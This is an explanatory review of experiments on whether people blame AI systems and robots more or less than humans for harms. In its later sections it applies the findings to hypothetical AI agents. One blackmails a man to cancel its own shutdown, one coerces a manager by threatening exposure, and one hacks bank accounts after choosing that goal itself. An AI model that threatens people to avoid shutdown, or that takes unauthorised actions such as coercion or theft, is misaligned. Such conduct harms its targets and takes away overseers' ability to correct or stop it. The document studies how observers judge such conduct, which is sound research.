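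In Franklin and colleagues' study, participants may have blamed automated drivers more than human drivers because they held machines to a higher standard. Those who trusted automated vehicles more did blame them more, though trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame. People also sometimes blame experts more because they expect better of them, but these participants thought the automated drivers were more likely to make mistakes. Sharing blame with the developers and manufacturer would not explain the gap either, since it should lower the machine's score.

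### Less blame for the machine

Work by the psychologist Daniel Shank and his coauthors suggests instead that people blame machines less than humans. Shank and DeSanti asked participants about seven real events in which AI systems had done something objectionable. In one, a passport photo system registered Asian applicants' open eyes as closed. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, participants considered these events moral violations and held the AI moderately responsible. The study did not show whether they would have blamed a human more. Maninger and Shank made that comparison with their matched scenarios, and participants blamed machines less than humans across the types of violation.

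*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a similar result for a business decision. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a human, a corporation or a robot decided to use a fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. Participants gave the robot some blame, but less than they gave the human or the corporation.

*Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker moral reactions to discrimination by an AI than by a human. The average reaction to education-based discrimination was 4.14 for an AI and 5.05 for a human. For age discrimination, the averages were 4.39 and 5.30. These scores measure a general moral response, so they may not reflect blame specifically.

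The most informative results come from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), because they show machines being blamed less than humans in some cases but not in others. Participants read about cars with a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who could step in. Each driver could be a human or a machine, and in every story a pedestrian died.

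In one kind of story, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that was a human or a machine. In the other kind, the primary driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to intervene. Both drivers had erred, and when one was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. In the first study, a human primary driver scored about 17 points higher for blame than a machine in the same role.

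Participants gave a machine driver a blame score of 68 when the secondary driver was also a machine, but only 57 for the same mistake when the secondary driver was human. The difference therefore comes from participants reducing a machine's blame when a negligent human is also to blame, not from general leniency toward machines. They also rated human and machine drivers as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine cannot explain the reduction.

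These scores do not measure blame of the machine alone, because Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, and ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it. In a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, people blamed humans and machines about equally.

### Equal blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, based their stories on real bail cases in Florida, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. The AI program or human advised the judge in one study, with 200 American participants, and made the bail decision in the other, with 194. Each participant read four cases involving a human and four involving an AI, and rated several kinds of responsibility on a seven-point scale.

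Participants gave humans and AI programs similar ratings for blame, for causing the outcome, and for liability, which here meant a duty to compensate anyone harmed. But they thought humans had more authority over the decision, more of the necessary skills, and a stronger obligation to make sure things went well.

This combination is hard to explain under the path model, in which weaker obligation and capacity should mean less blame for an unintended harm. Lima and colleagues point to an earlier step in the model, noting that participants thought humans and AI had contributed equally to the outcome. Alternatively, participants may have seen granting or denying bail as an intentional act, in which case, under the model, they would consider reasons instead of obligation and capacity.

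The experiments could also have missed a real difference. Participants rated blame and liability lower than other kinds of responsibility, which left little room for a gap between humans and AI to appear. Every participant also judged both humans and AI, which may have encouraged them to treat the two consistently. Still, later work offers some support for the finding of no difference. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was human.

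### Different rules for humans and robots

All these comparisons test whether observers judge machines more or less harshly than humans, on the assumption that observers hold both to the same standard. An influential 2015 study, *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, suggests that the standards themselves can differ. Bertram Malle, one of the psychologists behind the path model, and four other researchers ran two experiments with a total of 316 participants.

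*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a story in which a repairman or an advanced repair robot is inspecting the rails in a coal mine and sees a train with four miners on board. The train has lost its brakes and will hit a wall, killing all four. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner who is working there with a headset on. Participants judged what the repairman or robot should do, and how wrong and blameworthy the choice was.

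Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues' summary of the results, participants also thought the sacrifice was more permissible for the robot, and far fewer called it wrong. They blamed the human considerably more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for diverting it. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three later studies in which participants blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for acting.

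Leniency alone can't produce that reversal. Suppose observers give a human 60 points of blame for diverting the train and 40 for doing nothing. If they were simply more lenient toward robots, they might give the robot 45 and 30. If they were stricter, they might give it 75 and 50. Either way, diverting the train would still draw more blame. Enough leniency could make the two scores almost equal, but observers would blame the robot more for doing nothing only if they had a different view of what it ought to do. In the path model, this difference arises at the first step, where the observer decides whether anyone has broken a norm.

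In this dilemma, people may blame a robot less than a human for acting but more for refraining. A researcher who tested only one of those choices could therefore correctly report either less or more blame for the robot, depending on which choice they tested.

Later attempts to find this pattern have had mixed results. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found parallel blame judgments among Japanese and American participants. But when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight and statistically insignificant effect in the same direction. The trolley results in the table above are also mixed. In the third experiment, the averages resemble the 2015 pattern, with more blame for the human who acts and equal blame for the AI whether or not it acts, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The first experiment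 shows no sign of the pattern.

### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines

Hidalgo and colleagues claim that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which could explain the conflicting results. They assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either humans or machines in dozens of scenarios, including car accidents, biased hiring and a failed tsunami evacuation. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was.

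The researchers then modeled wrongness (W) as a function of harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant and individual differences between participants, one version of the model is:

- For machines: W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI
- For humans: W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

The last term lets intention matter more as the harm gets worse. If the action was unintentional (I = 0), only the first term remains, and harm counts nearly twice as much against a machine as against a human. If the harm is as great as possible (H = 1), going from no intention to full intention adds 0.135 to the machine's wrongness (0.303 minus 0.168) but 0.350 to the human's (0.513 minus 0.163). Intention therefore also matters for machines, though less than for humans, and Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that their slogan simplifies the results.

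Another claim is that people tend to see human actions as either clearly intentional or clearly accidental, but rate the intention behind machine actions somewhere in between. For example, people excuse a human driver more readily than a machine for swerving to avoid a falling tree and hitting a pedestrian, but they judge a human more harshly than a machine for discriminating against job applicants.

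People may give more weight to harm when judging machines and to intention when judging humans, which would explain several of the results above. Franklin and colleagues studied driving mistakes and found more blame for machines, while Hu and colleagues studied discrimination and found weaker reactions to machines. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) found the same general pattern among 625 British participants. This was not a very independent test, however, because Hidalgo had also worked on the book that supplied most of its nine scenarios.

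Other results are harder to reconcile with the claim:

- In the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, acting leaves one person dead and refraining leaves five dead. If people judged machines by outcomes, they should blame an AI less for acting. The students in the footbridge experiment gave the AI 54.0 for pushing and 36.9 for holding back, much as they did for a human.
- According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Stuart and Kneer found people less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. Their explanation was that a bad outcome sends people looking for a human to hold responsible, such as the AI's creator.
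- The pedestrian died in every one of Awad and colleagues' crashes, but the machine's blame still depended on who shared the driving.
- Even crash studies disagree with each other. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly.

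Hidalgo and colleagues' model uses harm and intention as inputs, which they call a "heroic assumption" because telling participants that a machine did something changes how harmful and intentional they think it was, as well as how wrong. They also measured wrongness rather than blame. Their claim is best understood as a rough pattern in which people judge machines more harshly for accidents and humans more harshly for intended harms. It doesn't reliably predict the result of a particular experiment.

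### Other reasons the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from which questions researchers asked. In the first trolley experiment, students blamed the AI more but did not reliably rate its behavior as more wrong. In the bail study, participants attributed different levels of authority and obligation to humans and AI, but not of blame. A researcher who asks only one of these questions, or averages several into a single score, can easily reach a different conclusion from someone who studied a similar case.

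Blame also depends on who else is involved. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine both contributed to a harm, observers shifted blame away from the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* similarly reports that a person was held more responsible for a bad outcome when working with an AI than when working with another human. Many of the scenarios in which machines receive more blame include no such person. Franklin and colleagues' automated cars, for instance, had no human driver. However, participants may imagine a programmer or a company even when the story doesn't mention one, and researchers rarely check whether they do.

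People's experience of AI has also changed. In 2015, most participants had to imagine an advanced repair robot, whereas someone today may use an AI agent at work. Experience could raise expectations and therefore blame, or it could make people more aware of the companies behind the systems. The published results show no clear trend. Franklin and colleagues found more blame for machines in the same year that Lima and colleagues found no difference, and the newest studies have found both equal blame and weaker reactions to machines. The studies also differ in their scenarios, countries and questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of time.

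### What reviews and newer studies add

Literature reviews also disagree. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* concludes that people tend to blame an AI more than a human when it causes harm. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about responsibility. In its pooled results from 12 studies, people held machines less responsible than humans by about half a standard deviation (g = −0.51, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.30). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 70% of people judging a human would assign more responsibility than the average person judging a machine.

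That difference is sizable, but it may not apply to observers. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which participants interacted with the human or machine, or imagined doing so. They also counted credit for good outcomes as well as blame for bad ones. The difference appeared in the online studies, where all the interactions were imagined, but was not significant in the laboratory studies, where they were all real. The effect of the setting therefore can't be separated from the effect of imagining the interaction. An observer who reads about an AI agent in the news is probably more like the online participants.

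*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) draws on 36 studies to examine what makes machines seem like moral agents. The studies point to humanlike behavior and cultural context, among other factors. If these factors vary between experiments, blame will probably vary too.

No study appears to have replicated the main human-machine comparisons with an agent based on a language model. The closest result is from Carro and Lagnado, who used a story about a user and an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Averaged over the three versions in their second study, participants blamed the AI and the user almost equally (means of 64.6 and 62.1), although they rated the AI higher as a cause (73.2 and 60.5). But these ratings don't compare blame for the same act, because the user made a request and the AI carried out the hacking. To learn whether people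 would blame a human hacker more than an AI, researchers would need another group to read about a person who received the same request and did the same thing.

### What this implies for threats

None of these studies tested a threat, so any prediction about one is an inference. An AI agent that threatens to reveal a man's affair unless he cancels its shutdown differs from most of the cases above because it acts rather than failing to act, and it states both its demand and the consequence of refusing.

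Hidalgo and colleagues' account predicts that observers will blame an AI agent less than a human for blackmail. In their model, people judge humans more harshly than machines when harm and intention are both high, and blackmail can do serious harm and is hard to see as an accident. The gap should widen if observers also doubt that the agent intended anything. But the account concerns wrongness rather than blame, and the first trolley experiment found a gap in blame without a reliable gap in wrongness.

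The 2015 mining study suggests that blame may depend on the purpose of the threat. People seem to expect robots to serve the greater good, so they might be more tolerant of an agent that threatens someone to prevent a disaster. They would not have that reason to excuse an agent that is only protecting itself or finishing a routine task, and might blame it as much as a human.

If Zhang, Wu and colleagues are right about emotion, a vivid and cruel threat should also narrow the gap in blame between machine and human. Observers would react to the cruelty, as they did to the push from the footbridge, and pay less attention to who was responsible for it. The sender's identity would matter more if the threat were a dry automated notice. People's aversion to machines making moral decisions suggests that they would blame the agent more than a human, because they would think it should never have been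 in a position to decide whether to threaten anyone.

Awad and colleagues' results suggest that blame for an AI agent's threat depends partly on what its operator does. An operator who ignores the agent while it threatens someone resembles the secondary driver who fails to intervene, so observers should blame the operator heavily and the agent less than if it had acted alone. If the operator told the agent to stop and it sent the threat anyway, the agent would resemble the driver who wrongly takes over, and observers should no longer reduce its blame.

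*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment closer to coercion, in which evaluators judged people who had received advice from a human or an AI. When people followed the advice, evaluators held human advisors more responsible than AI advisors. The researchers suggest that an AI may seem less capable of "true coercion" because it lacks intent and agency. But this result was exploratory and concerned advice, which people are free to ignore. By contrast, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* reports less blame for human advisors than for artificial ones.

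Observers seem most likely to blame an AI agent somewhat less than a human for the same act when a careless operator is involved, because people tend to blame machines less for intended harms and can also blame the operator. When the agent acts alone, the evidence is too divided to support a confident prediction.

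## How autonomy and apparent mind make an AI seem blameworthy

Observers may blame an AI agent more for a threat if it acted with more autonomy, choosing its own goal and methods without instruction, and also if they see a mind in it. Psychologists usually divide the mind that people perceive into agency, the capacity to plan, intend and control oneself, and experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure. Autonomy and apparent mind often go together, but an agent that picks its own methods can seem unfeeling, and a chatbot that seems warm and thoughtful may do only what its user asks.

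### Who chose the crime

Carro and Lagnado test autonomy most directly, with stories in which an AI system hacks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. In the first study, where the user asked only for money, participants blamed the system far more than the user. They also thought the system was better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 versus 38.1). When they explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the responses referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to the breaking of a norm.

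In the second study, about 160 new participants each read one of three versions:

- **Low autonomy:** Brown told the system to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank.
- **Medium autonomy:** Brown asked for money, as in the first study, and the system chose to hack the accounts.
- **High autonomy:** Brown asked for nothing. He told the system that he wanted to fund a political campaign, and the system concluded that money would increase its own influence and decided to hack the accounts.

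| Autonomy | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Cause: AI | Cause: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| Medium | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| High | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

Participants blamed Brown more when he had ordered the theft, even though the system carried it out in all three versions. People often assign more responsibility to whoever is closest to the outcome, but that can't explain this difference. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people treat an obedient system as a mechanism that passes on the user's decision, so they trace the harm back to the user. When the system makes its own decision, the link between the user and the harm looks weaker. People may expect more independence from a human in the same position, since a person who followed an AI's order to hack the bank received far more blame in another Carro and Lagnado study.

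The low and medium versions differ in more than autonomy. Only the low version called Brown a "malicious user" and had him ask for a crime, so his blame could have dropped by 37 points because he had done less wrong. The 26-point rise in the system's blame is better evidence of autonomy's effect, because the system committed the same theft in both versions. But Brown's conduct may explain part of that rise too, since Awad and colleagues found that people blame a machine less when a human is also at fault.

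Choosing the goal as well as the means is a big step in autonomy, but it changed the system's blame by only half a point. The wording may partly explain this. In the medium version, participants read that the system "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so they may already have thought it was fully in charge. The high version presented Brown's conversation as the trigger for the system's behavior, which may have made the system seem less independent. Observers may also care mainly about who chose the criminal part of the plan, because wanting money is harmless in itself. With just over 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a real difference of about 10 points.

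In the high version, Brown had only talked about his ambitions, but participants blamed him as much as when he had asked for money. Some may have wanted to blame a human, whatever he had done. Individual ratings also varied widely, so an average near the middle of the scale does not mean that most people thought he was half to blame.

If these results carry over to threats, blame will depend largely on who chose to make the threat. If an operator tells an agent to threaten a customer until he pays a bill, observers should mostly blame the operator, though they may still blame the agent somewhat, since the hacking system scored 47.4 for following orders. If the operator only asks the agent to get the bill paid and the agent decides to make threats, observers should blame the agent more. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh resembles the second case, provided the operator's account is true.

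### Machines that people call autonomous

Outside experiments, observers seldom know exactly who chose what. They may have only a general impression that a machine is autonomous, but this seems to be enough to make them blame it slightly more. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accident stories set in places such as factories and hospitals. In one, a machine on a car assembly line drives a metal rod into a worker's shoulder. Each participant read eight stories, four about an "autonomous robot" and four about a "machine". Apart from the label, the two versions of each story were identical, and none described the machine making a choice.

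In the first experiment, with 145 people, the robot label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29 points on seven-point scales. In the second, with 143 people, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35. Participants in the second experiment also rated experience close to zero for both robots and machines, so belief in a robot's feelings cannot explain the extra blame. Perceived agency could explain about half of it, since controlling for agency reduced the label's effect on blame from 0.29 to 0.14 in the first experiment and from 0.34 to 0.17 in the second.

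These figures don't show which judgment came first. People who already want to blame a machine might credit it with more agency to justify the blame, as Alicke's idea of blame validation would predict. The bank story offers a hint of this. Participants rated the AI system lower on foreseeing the losses when Brown had ordered the hacking (51.9) than when the system had chosen to hack (68.9), even though a system explicitly ordered to rob a bank has at least as much reason to expect the bank to lose money.

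In Dawtry and Callan's third experiment, 282 participants rated an armed military robot's agency before they read about any harm, so the harm could not have influenced those ratings. One version of the robot had better sensors, better tracking and less human oversight than the other. Participants then read about a raid in which the robot fired its machine gun and fatally wounded a girl, in circumstances that were not fully clear. They rated the more advanced robot higher on agency (4.24 versus 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 versus 2.95). Both blame scores were below the midpoint of 4, and participants blamed the commanding officer (about 5.0) and the robot's operator (about 4.8) much more.

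News coverage of AI agents could have a similar effect. Readers may blame software more for blackmail when a headline calls it an "autonomous agent" than when a headline calls the same software an "automated email system". The difference is likely to be small, though, and a third of a point on a seven-point scale would rarely determine whom an observer blames most.

### What people think a machine knows

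A machine can act without instructions and without knowing that it is harming anyone. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used a fertilizer experiment to test whether people blame robots because they attribute guilty states of mind to them. The 513 participants read about "Jarvis", who was a human employee, a corporation or an AI-driven robot. Jarvis either knew or did not know that the fertilizer pollutes groundwater. In half of the stories, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill. In the other half, rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody fell ill.

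Jarvis's knowledge affected blame much more than whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a corporation. By the researchers' measure, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for 4%. Participants rated the act as about equally wrong whoever did it, and they were about as willing to agree that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human or the corporation did. Few thought that any of the three wanted to pollute. This matches the legal idea of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without necessarily wanting the harm.

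To test whether people mean it literally when they say a robot "knows" something, Stuart and Kneer showed all participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. They had expected people to say, if pressed, that the robot didn't "really" know anything, but participants did not prefer the more cautious wording for it. Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really attribute knowledge to the robot, rather than only using words like "know" as shorthand for its behavior.

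This conclusion may be too strong. Half the participants had just read "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing that Jarvis knew may show only that they were paying attention. Participants also rated the four statements separately, so they could agree with all of them. Making them choose the single best description would have been a stricter test.

In a follow-up with 347 people, Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* varied how much the robot could understand. Every version calculated a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater and used the fertilizer anyway. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more capable version had all these concepts, could converse, and could form hypotheses about what people think and feel (theory of mind). The most advanced version also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for example,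 by associating the word with a low battery.

Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, although they considered the act about equally wrong for all three. The artificial emotions made no reliable difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a robot once it has theory of mind. The experiment can't confirm this, because the robots with theory of mind were also the only ones that had the concept of pollution. Participants may have blamed the simplest robot less just because it calculated a risk of pollution without knowing what pollution is.

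A threat is itself some evidence of what an AI agent understands. An agent that writes "cancel the shutdown or I will tell your wife" appears to know that the recipient is hiding an affair, that he fears exposure, and that this fear could change his decision. Because observers can read the message, they may be more confident that the agent knew what it was doing than they would be with a self-driving car, where they have to guess what the car registered before a crash.

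### What the machine looks like

Malle and Scheutz tested whether looks affect blame, which is useful to know because many AI agents have no body. They added drawings to the dilemma about a runaway train in a coal mine. The decision-maker was a stationary AI, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanlike robot or a human repairman. Both robots had the same written description.

In the first experiment, 633 participants took part, and those who read the standard wording blamed the human more when he diverted the train (47.9) than when he did not (27.8). They blamed the mechanical robot less for diverting the train (24.0) than for not diverting it (31.4). They blamed the humanlike robot about 10 points more for diverting, as they did the human, though by a smaller margin. This suggests that people apply human standards to a robot that looks human, although the difference between the two robots was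 not statistically reliable when compared directly. A second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce the pattern. It reappeared in a third experiment with 423 people, though the contrast between the mechanical robot and the human fell just short of significance.

Appearance also doesn't easily explain how people blamed the stationary AI. It looked the least human, but people blamed it in the same pattern as they blamed a human. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people had no clear picture of an "AI" and fell back on general ideas of right and wrong. That was in 2016, and people who now use chatbots every day probably have a clearer picture.

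Participants' written explanations may be more informative than the averages. In the three experiments, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of participants rejected blaming an artificial agent, usually because they thought it lacked moral capacities or held its programmers responsible. Fewer (12% to 17%) objected to calling its decision wrong. When the third experiment included pictures, 45% rejected blaming the stationary AI, compared with 26% for the two robots.

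Participants who objected to the question often set the blame scale to zero, so an average can combine two different views. If 30% of people enter zero and everyone else enters 60, the average is 42, a score nobody gave. A moderate average for an AI blackmailer might come from a minority who consider the question absurd and a majority who blame the AI quite heavily.

### Whether harm makes people see a mind

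Observers might see a mind in an AI because it caused harm, instead of blaming it because they already saw a mind. Research on victims gives some reason to expect this. Ward and colleagues found that people attributed more mind to a comatose patient, and even to a corpse, if someone had harmed it intentionally. According to moral typecasting theory, people think of moral events as having a doer and a receiver, and they see the doer as capable of planning, whether the deed is good or bad. Research on dehumanization predicts instead that people will attribute less mind to wrongdoers, whom they often see as less than fully human.

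*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) tested these predictions in three experiments, each with 112 to 129 participants. In the first, participants read about a caregiver robot that either attacked an elderly man or failed to support him when he tripped. They attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked. In the third, participants watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an elderly man or ran to help him as he fell. They rated the attacker lower on agency, experience and consciousness, whether it was a robot or a human.

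These results count against the idea that harm makes people see a mind in a machine, but they don't prove that harm makes a machine seem mindless. The animations had no neutral version, so the difference may have arisen because helping made the robot seem to have more of a mind, rather than because violence made it seem to have less. The second experiment used still images and included a robot that did nothing. That robot scored 2.42 for experience, the robot that attacked with a club scored 2.67, and the helpful robot scored 3.39. Helpfulness raised the score, while the violent robot scored about the same as the passive one. Agency ratings did not differ reliably in that experiment.

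The ratings of intention from the animations matter more for blame. Participants rated the kick as more intentional (6.30 out of 7) than the attempt to help (4.52), even though they attributed less mind to the attacker. These ratings did not differ reliably between the human and the robot. People can therefore consider an act deliberate even when they attribute relatively little mind to whoever performed it.

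### Blame without much mind

People attributed little mind to AI systems in the survey reported in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. A sample of 975 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each person rated half of the 26. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems on perceived agency, but only about as high as the lowest-rated animal. The AI systems were rated even lower on experience, and participants considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

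People gave higher ratings for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. The researchers measured this by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored about as high as a chimpanzee, but lower than a corporation or an adult human. Cicero scored relatively low, though it ranked first for agency. Perhaps people considered how much damage each system could do, since a car can kill someone and a board-game player can't. Still, people generally gave higher moral ratings to AI systems that they perceived as having more of a mind.

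It seems strange that people hold AI responsible while rating its mind somewhere between a rock's and a chicken's. Averaging explains some of this, because the people who blame AI may not be the same people who deny it a mind. The survey also asked about general capacities, whereas participants in most blame experiments judge a specific act after reading what the machine knew or decided. These differences don't fully explain why people blame something they credit with so little mind, and there are at least three possible explanations for the rest.

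Observers seem to blame an AI for a choice when they think it understands what it is choosing. Most of the evidence suggests that they don't also require feelings or a rich inner life. The bank system received more blame when it chose the crime, robots that seemed unfeeling still received more blame than ordinary machines, and artificial emotions added no blame in the second fertilizer experiment. That experiment also suggests that a choice alone is not enough, because the simplest robot made one too and received much less blame.

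Researchers could test whether blame depends on choice by describing two agents with the same abilities and varying only whether the agent had alternatives. One agent might send a threat because its operator had programmed it to do so after every refusal. The other might consider a polite reminder but choose a threat instead. If blame depends on choice, participants should blame the second agent more, even if they rate the two minds the same. They should also blame an agent more for a threat than for an accident, because "pay or I publish" implies that the sender can choose whether to publish.

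The second answer, that harm itself makes people see a mind, has the least support. Besides Swiderska and Küster's results, participants in the first fertilizer experiment blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants also thought the robot knew less than the human. A direct test would compare how much mind people see in a blackmailing agent when the target gives in and suffers with how much they see when the target ignores the message and nothing happens. If harm makes people see a mind, the agent should seem more like a mere program, and so less blameworthy, when the threat fails.

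By contrast, the fertilizer results suggest that observers might blame an agent more for a threat that leads to no harm. In an earlier version of their paper, Stuart and Kneer offer two explanations besides the search for a responsible human. People may use blame to teach, correcting the robot after a near miss but turning to the humans behind it after a disaster. Or they may want to make an example of someone, which doesn't work with a robot because publicly unplugging one doesn't deter others. Stuart and Kneer's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

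The third answer is that people use the word "blame" loosely for machines, as when someone blames a traffic jam for making them late. In the simplest version of this view, "blame" just means "cause", but the ratings don't fit that very well. When the bank system chose the hacking itself, its blame rating rose by 26 points, but its rating as a cause rose by only 17. The robots in the second fertilizer experiment all did the same thing, yet participants blamed them differently depending on what the robots could understand, which people don't consider when they blame a traffic jam.

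Participants may go along with the story and answer as if the machine were a person, without believing that it deserves anything. This possibility is hard to rule out. About a third of Malle and Scheutz's participants objected to blaming the machine, but they had to do so in a text box, and others may have had similar doubts without writing them down. Researchers could offer an explicit option such as "it caused this, but blame doesn't apply to it", and then ask those who still blame the machine what they think should happen to it. People who mean blame literally might want the agent to apologize or face a penalty. Those who use the word loosely would probably be content to have someone fix the agent or switch it off, and if it had sent a threat, they would probably be angry at whoever let it do so.

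## Whether a good reason lowers the blame

Observers might blame an AI agent less once they learn why it made a threat. Suppose an agent handles email and scheduling at a chemical plant. The manager orders the night shift to keep a reactor running even though its pressure valve has failed. The agent has found evidence that the manager padded his travel expenses, and it writes to him: "Cancel the order or I will send your expense claims to the board."

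People could say several easily confused things in the agent's favor. "The workers might have died, and nothing else would have stopped him in time" is a justification. Anyone who accepts it thinks the threat was right, or at least permissible. "A faulty sensor had convinced the agent that the valve was broken" is an excuse. The valve was fine and the threat was wrong, but the agent made an honest mistake. "Its training had rewarded it for getting results" is only an explanation. It gives a cause of the threat without claiming that the threat was permissible or the agent less at fault, although someone could try to use it as the basis for an excuse. Some explanations, such as "it wanted a hold over the manager", increase blame.

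The difference also affects the agent's developer and operator. If the threat was justified, they deserve little blame, because there was no wrong for them to prevent. If the agent was only excused, the threat was still wrong, so observers may look for someone else to blame.

In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle lists apologies, justifications and excuses as ways of responding to moral criticism. An apology normally admits both that the act was wrong and that the speaker is at fault, while a justification admits neither. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a justification appeals to a norm that overrides the broken one. At the plant, the overriding norm would be to protect the workers' lives. An observer can fully understand this reason and still deny that it permits blackmail.

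### A pilot, a drone and an AI with the same orders

People may accept a reason from a human more readily than from a machine. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, reports three experiments based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. In the scenario, the military is about to fire a missile at terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. The commanders have approved the strike, but a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the final decision and either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

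The researchers recruited 720 people for the first experiment. They excluded participants who denied in their written answers that a machine could be a moral decision-maker, which removed 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI. The results therefore describe only people willing to judge a machine morally.

Among those who remained, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel the strike and 15% thought he was wrong to launch it. For the two machines, 20% thought it was wrong to cancel and 28% thought it was wrong to launch. Blame followed a similar pattern. After the researchers adjusted for overall differences between the agents and between the two decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame on a 100-point scale for canceling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. In the unadjusted scores, participants blamed the pilot more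 than the machines for canceling (d = 0.28) and less for launching (d = 0.16). Both differences, measured in standard deviations, are small.

A second experiment, with 549 people, compared only the pilot and the AI and found a slightly larger gap (9.6 points in each direction after the same adjustment). Participants in the second and third experiments also said beforehand what the agent should do. About 83% thought the pilot should launch, 83% thought the AI should and 80% thought the drone should. People mostly favored the same choice for each agent but still assigned blame differently, whereas in the mining dilemma described earlier they expected different choices from a human and a robot.

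Malle and colleagues conclude that participants more readily accepted the chain of command as a justification for the pilot than for the machines. The pilot belongs to it, so he has a good reason to carry out an approved strike and a poor one to defy his commanders. A machine seems more independent, so the same orders give it less justification for launching and make its refusal less blameworthy.

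To test this explanation, the third experiment varied how independent each agent seemed. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot shrank and was no longer significant (d = 0.11). When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, he received 8.5 points more blame for canceling than for launching, compared with more than 20 points for an ordinary pilot. Both changes fit the explanation, but the change for the pilot was not significant (p = .07), and the nonsignificant difference between drone and pilot doesn't prove there was none. The researchers also inferred the justification from the pattern of blame. Asking participants whether the agent's orders justified what it did would be a more direct test.

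If the explanation is right, people might blame the agent at the chemical plant less than a human assistant who made the same threat, because the assistant would be defying his boss and the agent may not seem to have one in the same sense. But if a superior had approved the threat, the assistant could defend himself by citing that approval more easily than the agent could.

### When a machine gives its own reasons

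A machine can also offer a justification for its actions. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* cites earlier work in which justifications repaired trust in robots and reduced blame after the robots broke social norms. Elizabeth Phillips and Malle addressed trust in *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement*, a 2025 article on Brown University's list of Malle's publications.

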